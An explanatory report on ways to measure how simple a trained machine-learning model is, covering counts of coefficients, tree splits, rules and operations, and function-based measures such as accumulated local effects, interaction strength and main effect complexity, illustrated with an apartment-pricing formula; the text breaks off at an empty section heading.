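# Measuring how simple a trained AI model is, from its structure and from the inputs it uses

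## What does it mean to call a trained model simple?

In machine learning, a trained model is a rule for turning inputs into outputs that a computer has fitted to examples. The rule may be short enough to write on an index card, or it may contain billions of numbers. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure how simple a model is, including counting its coefficients or rules, measuring how sharply its output bends as an input changes, and counting the inputs it relies on. These measures often rank two models the same way, but sometimes they don't, because "simple" refers to several properties that a model need not have together.

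### A model that prices apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, needed a small model for experiments on how people use predictions, and theirs makes a convenient example. They took records of apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015 and described each apartment by eight features: its floor area in square feet, its numbers of bedrooms, of bathrooms and of rooms in all, its maintenance fee, how many days it had been up for sale, and how far it lay from the subway and from a school. A feature is one input variable of a model. Here it is a property of an apartment; elsewhere it may be a person's age, a pixel or a word. One of their models uses only two of the eight:

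price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The multipliers $350,000 and $1,000 are the model's coefficients. Linear regression, a learning algorithm, set them so that the formula's outputs came close to the recorded prices, and the researchers then rounded them for readability. The formula gives $840,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet that sold for $849,000. It gives $890,000 for another with one bathroom and 800 square feet that sold for $649,000.

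A trained model's prediction function is the rule it computes from inputs to outputs. The formula above is one way to write such a rule down. A table listing the formula's output for every combination of bathrooms and square feet would have the same prediction function, even though it would look nothing like the formula.

Training data are the examples the algorithm fits a model to. A flexible enough model can memorize these and still fail on new ones, so practitioners test it on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, warn that any use of the test examples during training or tuning can make the result look too good. They add that the result from a single split into training and test data can depend heavily on which examples land in each set, and that the usual remedy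 is to average over several splits.

Performance is a score for how well the outputs match the truth. On the two apartments above, the formula misses by $9,000 and $241,000, an average error of $125,000. Another common score is the share of variance explained. It is 82% for the apartment models, which means that their squared errors add up to 18% of the total from guessing the average price every time.

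### Three things that can be complex

When people talk about a model's "complexity", they may mean that of the family of models the algorithm searched, the written form of the model it returned, or the function that model computes.

*Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula ax² + bx + c to show how a model can be simpler than its family allows. The family contains every parabola, but when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, the formula gives the straight line x + 1. The paper calls the upper limit on a family's complexity its expressive capacity, and reports that a trained neural network is often far less complex than that limit.

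Learning theory has a precise measure of capacity, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of data points that a family of models can label in every possible way. Three points can carry yes-or-no labels in 2³ = 8 ways, and if the points don't lie in a row, a straight line across the plane can separate the yeses from the noes in all eight cases. No set of four points allows all sixteen labelings, so the family of straight lines has a VC dimension of three. A low VC dimension guarantees, with high probability and given enough data, that error on the training data is close to error on new data.

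The capacity of a family of models is a poor guide to how simple any one model in it is. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the standard example of the family sin(αx), which has one adjustable number but infinite capacity. For any number of points, there is a set of that size that the family can label in every possible way by varying α. A family can also have low capacity when all its models are complicated. A family of just two very complicated formulas can't label even two points in all four possible ways, so its capacity is tiny, but whichever formula the algorithm returns is still very complicated.

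The second sense, the model as written down, is the one most people think of first. One counts the coefficients of a formula, or the leaves of a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in a prediction, called a leaf). But the count depends on the notation. The expression (x + 1)² − x² − x is longer than x + 1 but equal to it. An earlier paper by Sterkenburg under the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), argues that for any rule that is short in one language, someone can design another language in which it is long. This limits what description length can establish, but I think the limit matters less in practice than in principle.

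Many problems have a notation that everyone would use anyway. For polynomials, the same paper concedes that a straight line is naturally simpler than a parabola.

In the third sense, simplicity depends only on the prediction function, not on how it is written. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, measure complexity this way, from inputs and outputs alone. Both spellings of x + 1 then get the same score. However, such measures ignore whatever is convenient about a model's form. Molnar and colleagues point out that a short decision tree, easy to print and follow, can score as complex.

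The measures below all describe a single trained model, either how it is written down or the function it computes. The capacity of a family of models is a separate topic, studied in learning theory.

### Two kinds of measure

Measures of a single model's simplicity fall roughly into two kinds. Model-based measures assess the complexity of the model itself, using its parts, its description length or the shape of its prediction function. Feature-based measures count the input features the model relies on.

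A model can be very simple in one sense and very complex in another, as two toy models show. The first predicts an apartment's price from square footage alone, using a formula with 200 different wave-shaped terms, each with its own coefficient. The second adds up a hundred features, each with a coefficient of 1.

| | 200-term formula in one feature | Plain sum of a hundred features |
|---|---|---|
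| Features used | 1 | 100 |
| Coefficients | 200 | 100 |
| Shape of each feature's effect | a curve with many bends | a straight line |

The first model is a hundred times simpler by feature count, but more complex by number of coefficients and by shape. Model-based measures can also conflict with each other. If the long formula were cut to 50 terms, the first model would have fewer coefficients than the second, but its curve might be as crooked as before. It isn't obvious which model a person would prefer. One could draw the first as a single curve and read prices off it. The second needs a hundred additions, but anybody can say in one sentence what happens when a feature goes up by one.

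A feature count also depends on what someone chose to treat as a feature. Sterkenburg describes a river camera that has to recognise seabass, whose designer reduces each picture to two features, the size of the main object and the average brightness. If the raw picture were used instead, there would be one feature for every pixel.

Feature importance measures how much a model relies on a feature, meaning how much the feature contributes to the model's predictions or to its performance. These two contributions can differ, because a feature may change predictions a lot without making them more accurate.

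Ablation removes the information in a feature, usually by replacing its value with an average, a constant or a random draw. Fixing square footage at 900 in the apartment formula lowers the prediction for a two-bathroom apartment of 1,990 square feet from $2,430,000 to $1,340,000. One metric in the benchmark *BEExAI* (2024) ablates the most important tenth of the features, then the most important fifth, and so on up to all of them, and tracks performance at each step.

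Researchers sort the same measures differently, so the labels "model-based" and "feature-based" are not a fixed standard. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use "model-based" for restricting a model's form while building it, and they put sparsity (having few nonzero parts) in that category. Molnar and colleagues treat the number of features and two measures of the function's shape as three aspects of one complexity. Karl and colleagues discuss the number of features separately from their interpretability measures, though they also call it a suitable proxy for complexity. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) measures the complexity of an explanation by how importance is spread over the features, without using the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 sources on evaluating explanations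 of AI models. They place measures of size under "parsimony" and most tests that disturb the inputs under "fidelity", and they also complain that the field uses words such as interpretability and transparency inconsistently.

### Why people measure simplicity

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people want to understand how a model works when test scores fail to capture what they want from it in use. Lipton's example, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. Held-out data from the same hospitals contain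 the same pattern, so testing on them would not reveal the problem. A person who can read the model might notice that it treats asthma as lowering the risk.

The apartment formula has a flaw of this sort, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom however few bedrooms there are. For a made-up apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gives $1,516,000, $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. A reader can see this flaw in a formula with two coefficients, but in a model with thousands, someone would have to happen to try the right test case to find it.

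People also measure simplicity to choose between models that perform about equally well. Karl and colleagues list reasons to prefer the one with fewer features: its predictions may be easier to relate to its inputs, and each extra feature can cost money to measure or store. Sometimes the users decide how simple a model must be. *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* (2016) used clinicians' guidelines for an acceptable model. The clinicians' existing manual scoring systems had 8 to 15 rules on average, with one or two features in each, so the researchers looked for models with a simple form and fewer than 20 features.

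Simplicity is harder to compare between models of different types. Nobody has a good way to decide whether a tree with twelve leaves is simpler than a formula with twelve coefficients. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen supposedly interpretable methods on 216 datasets but declined to rank them by interpretability because, they argued, no consistent and objective comparison across types exists. They used sparsity as a proxy for interpretability among linear models and tree size among trees. Measures taken from the prediction function are appealing largely because they apply to every type of model.

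### What a number can tell about understanding

Interpretability is how well a given person can understand a model for a given task. Simulatability is the narrower ability to work out what the model will output for a given input. Lipton describes it as being able to step through every calculation in reasonable time, and notes that it may depend on the size of the whole model or on the work needed for one prediction. The two can differ greatly. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 leaves, too many to hold in mind, but any single prediction takes only ten answers. Lipton also doubts that any type of model is interpretable by nature, since a large enough linear formula or rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

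An advantage of simulatability is that it can be tested, although *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no set protocol exists. That study scored people's answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured the distance between the model's prediction and a person's guess at it, so a guess of $800,000 when the model predicts $1,000,000 is a simulation error of $200,000. Someone with a low error on this test might still miss the bathroom flaw.

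Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that interpretability is a latent property, meaning that nobody can set or observe it directly. It has to be inferred, much as psychologists infer intelligence from answers to test questions. Designers can change factors such as the number of features, whether the coefficients are visible, or the layout of the screen. Researchers can then observe whether people can predict the model's output, follow it when it is right, and catch it when it is wrong. A given factor may improve one of these outcomes and leave another unchanged or make it worse.

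On this view, every measure of simplicity describes a factor that may influence how well people understand a model, and whether it does has to be tested with people. The apartment experiments support this. Some participants saw the two-feature model with its coefficients, and others saw the same model as a closed box. The first group predicted the model's outputs better, but any number computed from the model would be the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

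It also leaves out who wants to understand the model and what the features mean. Murdoch and colleagues observe that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same model. The clinicians' guidelines for the clock-drawing test asked that the model use the most understandable of several equally useful features, but a count of features doesn't reflect that choice. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) concedes that a model with low scores on all its complexity measures can still be complex. It defends the measures with a more modest claim, which seems right, that if a model uses few features, each of which only ever pushes the prediction upward, and none of which changes the effect of another, then a person can summarise its behaviour in a sentence or two. Only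 a test on people can show whether they do better with such a model. Dembinsky and colleagues call such tests the gold standard for explanations, and say that researchers often compute a number instead because it saves time and money.

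## How is complexity read off a model's parts?

The most common way to measure a model's complexity is to count something in its written form. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, give the usual examples: the nonzero coefficients of a linear model, the depth of a decision tree, and the number of rules in a rule-based model. These counts take almost no computation, and anyone who has the model can check them. But every count treats some unequal parts as equal, and the same prediction function can be short when written as one type of model and very long when written as another.

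### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. People usually measure it by the number of coefficients that aren't zero, which is two for the apartment formula. (The constant, −$260,000, normally doesn't count.)

This count doesn't reflect how large the coefficients are. If the formula also added one cent for every day an apartment had been up for sale, the count would rise from two to three, although a hundred days would change the price by only one dollar. The count also depends on how the data is encoded. A neighbourhood feature with ten possible values typically enters a linear model as nine yes-or-no columns, each with its own coefficient, so a single feature can add nine to the count.

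Even when a model has few coefficients, a reader can't always take each one at face value. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Dropping those three features makes the model smaller but could make the vaccination coefficient more misleading.

### Decision trees

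Each yes-or-no question in a decision tree is a split, and a tree with n splits has n + 1 leaves. Ranking trees by their number of splits, leaves or total nodes therefore gives the same order. Depth, the number of splits on the longest path, can give a different order. A tree with eight leaves has depth 3 if every path has three splits, but depth 7 if the splits form a single chain.

The standard measures of a decision tree's size are still its depth and its number of nodes or leaves. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) measures a tree's size by node count and maximum depth. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) limited trees to depth 3 and added a penalty of 0.01 per leaf to the error rate, so an extra leaf was worth adding only if it reduced the error rate by at least one percentage point.

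A decision tree's depth and number of leaves don't show which features its splits test. A path with four splits may test four different features once each, or one feature, such as square footage, four times. Upadhya and Cohen argue that repeated splits on one feature make it hard to see what the tree has learned about that feature, because its effect is spread across several levels.

### Rule sets

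A rule set is a collection of if-then rules that can be read in any order. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines four quantities for it. The size of the set is its number of rules, and the length of a rule is its number of conditions. A rule's cover is the examples in the data that meet its conditions, and the overlap of two rules is the examples that meet the conditions of both.

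Suppose one rule labels apartments with two or more bathrooms "expensive" and another labels apartments under 900 square feet "cheap". Of 100 apartments, 30 meet the bathroom condition, 40 meet the size condition, and 5 meet both. A set of two rules, each of length one, looks very simple, but it also needs a tie-breaking procedure for the 5 apartments that meet both conditions and a default label for the 35 that meet neither. In experiments by Lakkaraju and colleagues, between 14% and 22% of cases needed a tie-break or a default label.

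Measured overlap can also be too low. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) note in *No silver bullet* that this definition counts only examples in the dataset. If the dataset had no small apartment with two bathrooms, the measured overlap would be zero, and the conflict would appear only when the model was given such an apartment.

In a rule list, an "else" joins each rule to the one before, so a rule's length can understate how many conditions a reader has to consider. In a medical example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the third rule predicts diabetes from two conditions, one on body mass index and one on age. It applies only to patients who match neither of the first two rules, which have three conditions and one condition respectively, so a reader has to consider six conditions to know when it applies.

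Even the number of conditions depends on how someone writes the rules. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the number of lines in a rule set, the number of terms in each line, the number of times terms recur, and the use of intermediate concepts. If three rules all require "two or more bathrooms and at least 1,200 square feet", they contain six conditions in total. Defining such an apartment as "large" on a separate line and writing "large" in each rule reduces the conditions to five, but it increases the lines to four and adds a new word to remember.

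Applied work often compares such numbers with a fixed threshold. *Chaos-Embedded Multi-Objective Intelligent Optimization-Based Explainable Classification Model for Determining Cherry Fruit Fly* (March 2026) reports an average of 3.45 conditions per rule and treats anything under five as interpretable. It also reports that the rules cover 82% of the test data, which seems more useful to know because short rules don't help a grower whose orchard they don't cover.

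### Neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result or zero, whichever is larger. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and their number is the usual measure of its size. Suppose a network takes the eight apartment features as inputs and has two layers of 16 units followed by a single output. It has 144 parameters in the first layer, 272 in the second and 17 at the output, for a total of 433.

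The design sets the number of parameters before training, so the number is the same whether or not the network learns something complicated. Those 433 parameters could compute the two-coefficient apartment formula, at least for apartments to which it gives a positive price. One unit in the first layer would hold the formula's three numbers, one unit in the second layer would pass the result along, and all but five of the parameters would be zero.

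Counting only nonzero parameters would account for this case, but training rarely leaves weights at exactly zero unless it is designed to. For networks with billions of parameters, researchers have used other measures, such as description length and the size of the part of the network that performs a given task.

### Counting the steps of one prediction

All these counts describe a whole model, so they can be a poor guide to the work needed for one prediction, as the tree with 1,024 leaves showed. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object to node counts for this reason in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*.

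In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) count the arithmetic and Boolean operations that a model performs on one given input. They call this the runtime operation count. Boolean operations are checks that come out true or false, while arithmetic operations include additions, multiplications and, in their grouping, retrieving a stored value. They rewrote the prediction code of three standard types of model in plain Python and counted the operations as the code ran. They intended the count to approximate the effort of working out a prediction by hand, and tested it in a study with 1,000 participants.

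Their example is a tree with two features, a and b. The input a = −80, b = 200 ends at a leaf at depth 5 and takes 17 operations, 6 arithmetic and 11 Boolean. The input a = −64, b = 115 ends at depth 10 and takes 32, of which 11 are arithmetic and 21 Boolean. Each split costs three operations: one to retrieve a value, one to check whether the node is a leaf, and one to choose a branch. The totals fit if the leaf at the end costs two more, a retrieval and a check:

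operations = 3 × depth of the leaf + 2

This gives 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 and 3 × 10 + 2 = 32. The same tree is therefore almost twice as complex for one input as for the other, although its number of leaves is fixed. Of the two eight-leaf trees described above, the balanced one takes 11 operations on every input, while the chain takes from 5 to 23, depending on the input.

A single number for the whole tree must be either the worst case or some average, and an average depends on which inputs the tree receives. If 90% of inputs ended at depth 5 and the rest at depth 10, the average would be 18.5 operations; with the proportions reversed, it would be 30.5.

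A logistic regression (a linear model that converts its total into a probability) or a neural network uses all its coefficients or weights for each prediction, so the operation count is the same for every input. For these models, the count adds little to an ordinary count of parts, so it is mainly useful for trees.

The operation count gives every operation the same weight, so checking whether a node is a leaf counts as much as multiplying −218 by 0.2. A person looking at a printed tree can see where a path ends, but may need a calculator for the multiplication. The count also ignores parts of the tree that the input doesn't reach. A tree could have a million leaves and still take 17 operations on most inputs, so the count is useful for checking one decision but not for understanding what the tree does in general.

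### The same rule in different forms

A harder test for structural counts is to write one rule in several forms. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and the model should output yes when x₁ + x₂ > 1. A linear model needs three numbers for this, a coefficient of 1 for each feature and a threshold of 1.

On a square with x₁ along the bottom and x₂ up the side, the boundary between yes and no is a diagonal. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only divide the square into rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, so its boundary is a staircase, which no finite number of splits can make match the diagonal exactly.

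A tree can approximate the diagonal by cutting the square into k vertical strips of equal width, then cutting each strip horizontally where the diagonal crosses its middle. That takes k − 1 vertical cuts and k horizontal ones, or 2k − 1 splits. In each strip the tree mislabels two triangles with an area of 1/(8k²) each, so in total it mislabels 1/(4k) of the square. That is 5% of the square with 9 splits and 1% with 49. But if the vertical cuts are arranged well, no path in the 49-split tree is longer than six splits, so no prediction takes more than 20 operations.

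A tree can also have the advantage over a linear model. Let x₁ and x₂ be yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and 0, and let the answer be yes when exactly one of them is yes. A tree can compute this with three splits, testing x₁ and then x₂ on both sides. A linear model can't compute it from x₁ and x₂ alone. Suppose the model answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. Either feature alone must give a yes, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t, and w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The model must answer no when both features are 0, so t can't be negative, and 2t ≥ t. Then w₁ + w₂ > t, so the model wrongly answers yes when both features are 1. To get this case right, a linear model needs an additional feature, such as the product of x₁ and x₂.

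A tree and a rule set that represent the same function can also differ greatly in length. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that the two forms have equal expressive power, meaning that each can represent any function the other can. Suppose twenty yes-or-no features are grouped into ten pairs, and the answer is yes if both members of any pair are yes. A rule set needs ten rules with two conditions each. A tree that tests the pairs in order needs 2,046 splits, because each pair can fail at its first member or its second, and the tree must repeat the tests for all the remaining pairs after each kind of failure.

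| Answer yes when | Linear formula with a threshold | Tree, one feature per split | Rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 | 3 numbers | 49 splits, with 1% error | 25 rules, with 1% error |
| exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is yes | impossible | 3 splits | 2 rules |
| both members of any of ten pairs are yes | impossible | 2,046 splits | 10 rules |

Similar gaps appear with real data. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* (Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, 1994) reports tests of OC1, a program that builds trees whose splits compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The task was to tell stars from galaxies using 14 measurements of each of 4,192 faint objects in astronomical images. OC1's trees had 13 leaves on average and were 95.0% accurate. Trees from C4.5, a well-known program that tests one feature per split, averaged 78 leaves and 93.3% accuracy.

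About three quarters of the sixfold gap between 13 and 78 leaves comes from differences between the programs other than the number of features per split. When Murthy and colleagues restricted OC1 to one feature per split, its trees averaged 29 leaves and 94.0% accuracy. Counting leaves also ignores how much each split contains. The researchers concede in a footnote that a tree with fewer leaves may hold more information, because its tests are more complex. A tree with 13 leaves has 12 splits, each with 14 coefficients and a threshold, which makes up to 180 numbers. A 78-leaf tree with one feature per split is simpler by this count, because its 77 splits each need only a feature and a threshold, for a total of 154 numbers.

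In 2025, Upadhya and Cohen introduced trees in which each node applies a curve to one feature and branches on whether the result is above zero. On a toy dataset, their tree needs two nodes, while an ordinary tree needs six splits. They also prove that the saving has no upper limit. Their proof uses a single feature whose correct label alternates in stripes along its range. An ordinary tree needs more splits as the number of stripes grows, while one curve can handle them all. The researchers reasonably count it as an advantage that a person can look at a plot of the curve. But their program builds each curve with a small decision tree inside the node, so many of the splits that seem to be saved are still in the model and are left out of the node count.

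### Parts that do nothing

A structural count can also rise without any change in the prediction function. For example, a tree that predicts "yes" only when x₁ and x₂ are both "yes" needs two splits. Replacing one of its "no" leaves with a split on x₃ that leads to "no" on both sides gives a tree with three splits that computes the same function. Adding more such splits can raise the count indefinitely.

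Trimming splits with identical leaves is easy, but it doesn't remove all redundancy. A tree might test x₁ first, then x₂ on both sides, and answer yes exactly when x₂ is yes. None of its three splits leads to two identical leaves, yet a single split on x₂ would give the same answers.

McTavish and colleagues measured how common this is. They used records of 6,907 people released from prison, with seven features each and a label for whether the person was arrested again within two years. They listed every tree of depth 3 or less that scored within 0.02 of the best, and found about 12,785 on average over five divisions of the data. With splits that lead to identical leaves removed, 3,913 trees remained, but these had only 2,135 different prediction functions. So even without those splits, nearly half the trees duplicated another tree's function.

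The operation count has the same problem, because it also depends on the order of the splits. The rule "x₁ and x₂" has two equally good trees, one testing x₁ first and the other x₂. When x₁ is no and x₂ is yes, the tree that starts with x₁ stops after one split and takes 5 operations, while the other needs both splits and takes 8.

For trees, at least, there are good remedies. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast method for deciding whether two trees compute the same function. It compares every path in one tree with every path in the other, looking for two that the same input could follow but that end in different predictions. If there are none, the trees are equivalent. McTavish and colleagues rewrite each tree as a minimal list of the combinations of conditions that lead to each answer. Equivalent trees get the same list, so a count taken from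 it doesn't depend on which tree the learning algorithm returned.

### Which comparisons the counts support

Structural counts are useful for comparing models of the same type. Few people would dispute that a tree with 8 leaves is simpler than one with 80 if both use the same features and the same kind of split, and neither has redundant branches. Counts are also useful for comparing two linear models with the same encoding of the data, or two rule sets with similar coverage and overlap. Small differences mean less, since a tree with 11 leaves may be deeper than one with 12.

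Counts from different types of model have no common unit. The decision tree's 49 splits and the linear model's three numbers for x₁ + x₂ > 1 describe almost the same function, so the difference between the counts measures how well each type of model suits a diagonal boundary.

Kohler and colleagues tried to create a common unit of complexity by rewriting every model as a plain Python program with every operation spelled out. The models were linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees with weighted sums in their splits, and small neural networks, all trained to imitate neural networks that control simulated robots and play video games. They measured each program's size in bytes and the time it took to choose one action. Without the rewriting step, models of the same type had almost the same scores even when their numbers of parameters were very different.

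Even with all the models written in one language, the ranking depended on the measure. Trees were simpler than neural networks by running time, since running a tree follows only one path. By program size, a network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Lipton separated these two kinds of simulatability, and a common language doesn't settle which of them matters. Program size also depends on the language. A weighted sum is short in Python, but a language with no multiplication sign would make the linear formulas much longer and leave the ordinary trees unchanged.

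## How can complexity be measured from a model's predictions alone?

The rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 took three numbers to write as a linear model and 49 splits to approximate as a tree, but the two models' predictions are almost identical. Any measure computed only from inputs and outputs therefore gives them nearly the same score. Such a measure also works on models available only through an online interface, but it needs a set of inputs to try, and the score can change with the inputs chosen.

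### Main effects and interactions

Most of these measures start by writing the prediction function f as a sum of simpler parts:

f(x) = constant + main effects + interactions

A main effect is the part of a prediction that depends on one feature alone. An interaction is the part that arises because the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The apartment formula has only main effects. Suppose the average apartment has 1.5 bathrooms and 1,000 square feet. The constant is the average prediction, $1,265,000. The main effect of bathrooms is $350,000 × (bathrooms − 1.5), and that of floor area is $1,000 × (square feet − 1,000). For the apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, these effects are −$175,000 and −$250,000. Adding them to the constant gives the same $840,000 as before.

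If an extra bathroom raised the predicted price of a large apartment more than that of a small one, the model would also have an interaction between bathrooms and size, so no sum of one-feature terms could reproduce its predictions.

A full decomposition has a part for every possible set of features. The eight apartment features give 2⁸ = 256 parts, including 28 for pairs and 56 for triples, so hardly anyone computes them all. The parts also aren't unique without further rules. *Functional Decomposition*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that adding anything to a main effect and subtracting it from the largest interaction term leaves the total unchanged.

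Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is one set of rules that removes this freedom. It defines a feature's main effect as the average prediction at a given value of that feature, minus the overall average. Whatever the main effects don't account for is interaction. If the features are independent, the parts are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the predictions.

These rules can give a feature an effect of its own even when the formula has no separate term for it. For example, x₁·x₂ looks like a pure interaction, but if both features are always positive, averaging over x₂ gives x₁ its own effect. This is reasonable because, as the same chapter notes, raising x₁ then raises the prediction whatever the value of x₂.

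### How accumulated local effects work

Partial dependence is the most popular way to estimate the effect of one feature. To find the partial dependence of price on floor area at 700 square feet, one sets the floor area of every apartment in the data to 700, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other floor areas gives a curve.

But some of the apartments would then be unrealistic, with 700 square feet and five bathrooms. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, argues that we can't expect a flexible model to predict reliably so far from its training data, so the curve may be unreliable too. Averaging only over apartments that really have about 700 square feet would avoid these cases, but it would attribute to floor area the effects of everything that tends to vary with it, such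 as the number of bathrooms.

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages differences between predictions. To get the ALE curve for floor area, one first divides the apartments into intervals by size, usually with the same number of apartments in each. For every apartment between 700 and 900 square feet, one subtracts the prediction at 700 from the prediction at 900, keeping its other features unchanged. If the difference is $150,000 for apartments with one bathroom and $250,000 for those with two, and the interval holds equal numbers of both, the curve rises by the average, $200,000, over that interval. Adding up the rises from left to right gives the whole curve, and subtracting a constant makes its average over the data zero.

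Each apartment stays close to its real size, so few unrealistic combinations arise. The number of bathrooms is the same in both predictions, so its effect cancels out. But the $200,000 average is wrong for every apartment in the interval, and this error is the interaction that the main effect leaves out.

*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, another chapter of the textbook, compares ALE with partial dependence on a model that adds two strongly correlated features, except in one corner of the input space that contains no data, where it always outputs 2. This corner causes steep jumps in the partial dependence curves, while the ALE curves are straight lines. The chapter acknowledges that the corner would matter if the model later had to handle inputs from it.

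### Number of features used

Molnar and colleagues proposed three measures that need only predictions and data: the number of features used (NF), interaction strength (IAS) and main effect complexity (MEC).

NF is the easiest to compute. To check one feature, one draws M examples from the data, replaces the feature's value in each with a different value from the data, and compares the predictions before and after. If any prediction changes, the feature counts as used.

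Molnar and colleagues tested this on the Boston Housing data. For linear models, NF always equalled the number of nonzero coefficients. For decision trees, it was off by an average of 0.28 features with M = 10 and 0.02 with M = 50, and was always exact with M = 500. The check is most likely to miss a feature that matters for only a few inputs. If replacing a value changes the prediction 1% of the time, 50 draws have about a 60% chance of missing the feature, and 500 draws have less than a 1% chance.

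Like a count of coefficients, NF takes no account of how large each feature's effect is.

### Interaction strength

IAS is the share of the variance in a model's predictions that the main effects miss. One adds the ALE curves to the average prediction to get a main-effects version of the model, then compares it with the real one over the n examples in the data:

IAS = Σ (prediction − main-effects prediction)² / Σ (prediction − average prediction)²

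This formula doesn't include the true outcomes, so it describes the model, not its accuracy. An IAS of 0 means the main effects reproduce the predictions perfectly.

The function f = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁·x₂ shows how the number behaves. Suppose the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A small increase in x₁ changes the prediction at a rate of 1 + c·x₂, which averages 1 because x₂ averages 0. The main effect of x₁ is therefore x₁ itself, and likewise for x₂, which leaves c·x₁·x₂ as the interaction. The main effects have a variance of 1 each and the interaction has a variance of c². The three terms are uncorrelated, so the total is 2 + c², and

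IAS = c² / (2 + c²)

IAS is 1/3 at c = 1 and 2/3 at c = 2. For f = x₁·x₂ alone, the average rate of change is zero, so both ALE curves are flat, there are no main effects, and IAS is 1.

That last result depends on the features having a mean of zero. If both have mean m instead, still with variance 1, the product's main effects have a total variance of 2m², and IAS = 1/(1 + 2m²). The IAS is then 1/3 at m = 1 and only about 0.05 at m = 3, even though the prediction function is the same. Two hospitals that computed the IAS of one shared model on their own patients could therefore get quite different answers.

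The score also depends on which output is measured. Suppose the rule is x₁ + x₂ > 1, both features are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and the output is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The main effects are then straight lines that account for two thirds of the variance, so IAS is 1/3 for the linear model and almost exactly 1/3 for the 49-split tree. But if the linear model outputs the sum x₁ + x₂ and leaves the threshold to the user, its IAS is 0. A model that multiplies two positive features has an interaction when it predicts a price, but none when it predicts the logarithm of the price. Models can be compared fairly only if their outputs are on the same scale.

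A low IAS helps anyone who wants to explain a model with one curve per feature. In a simulation with 500 data points and four features, Molnar and colleagues trained a linear model, a support vector machine (which predicts from similarity to training examples) and a sum of many trees. The higher a model's IAS was, the less well its averaged curves represented individual examples.

### Main effect complexity

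MEC measures how many numbers it takes to describe the main effects. For each feature, one fits a straight line to the ALE curve. If the line explains at least 95% of the curve's variance, it is good enough. If not, one breaks the line into two segments, then three, and so on, until the fit reaches 95% or the number of segments reaches a chosen maximum. Finally, one flattens any segment whose slope isn't needed to stay above 95%. The score for the feature is

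number of segments + number of sloped segments − 1

A straight line scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A V-shaped curve needs two sloped segments and scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. A single jump between two flat levels scores 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, the same as a straight line.

The MEC of the whole model is an average over the features, weighted by the variance of each main effect. If one feature has a straight-line effect that accounts for nine tenths of the total variance of the main effects, and another has a curve that scores 5, the model's MEC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. (Anyone who programs this from the paper should follow its text. The printed algorithm leaves out the "1 −" in the definition of explained variance and counts only upward slopes.)

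The 95% threshold means small wiggles don't count. Molnar and colleagues chose it by eye, after finding that anything from 90% to 99% gave sensible-looking fits. The number of intervals chosen for the ALE curve can also affect the score. According to the textbook, a curve with many intervals may be shaky, and one with few may hide real bends.

The three measures distinguish between the toy models introduced at the start of this report. The formula with 200 wave-shaped terms in one feature has an NF of 1, an IAS of 0 and a high MEC. The plain sum of a hundred features has an NF of 100, an IAS of 0 and an MEC of 1.

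### Seven models on four datasets

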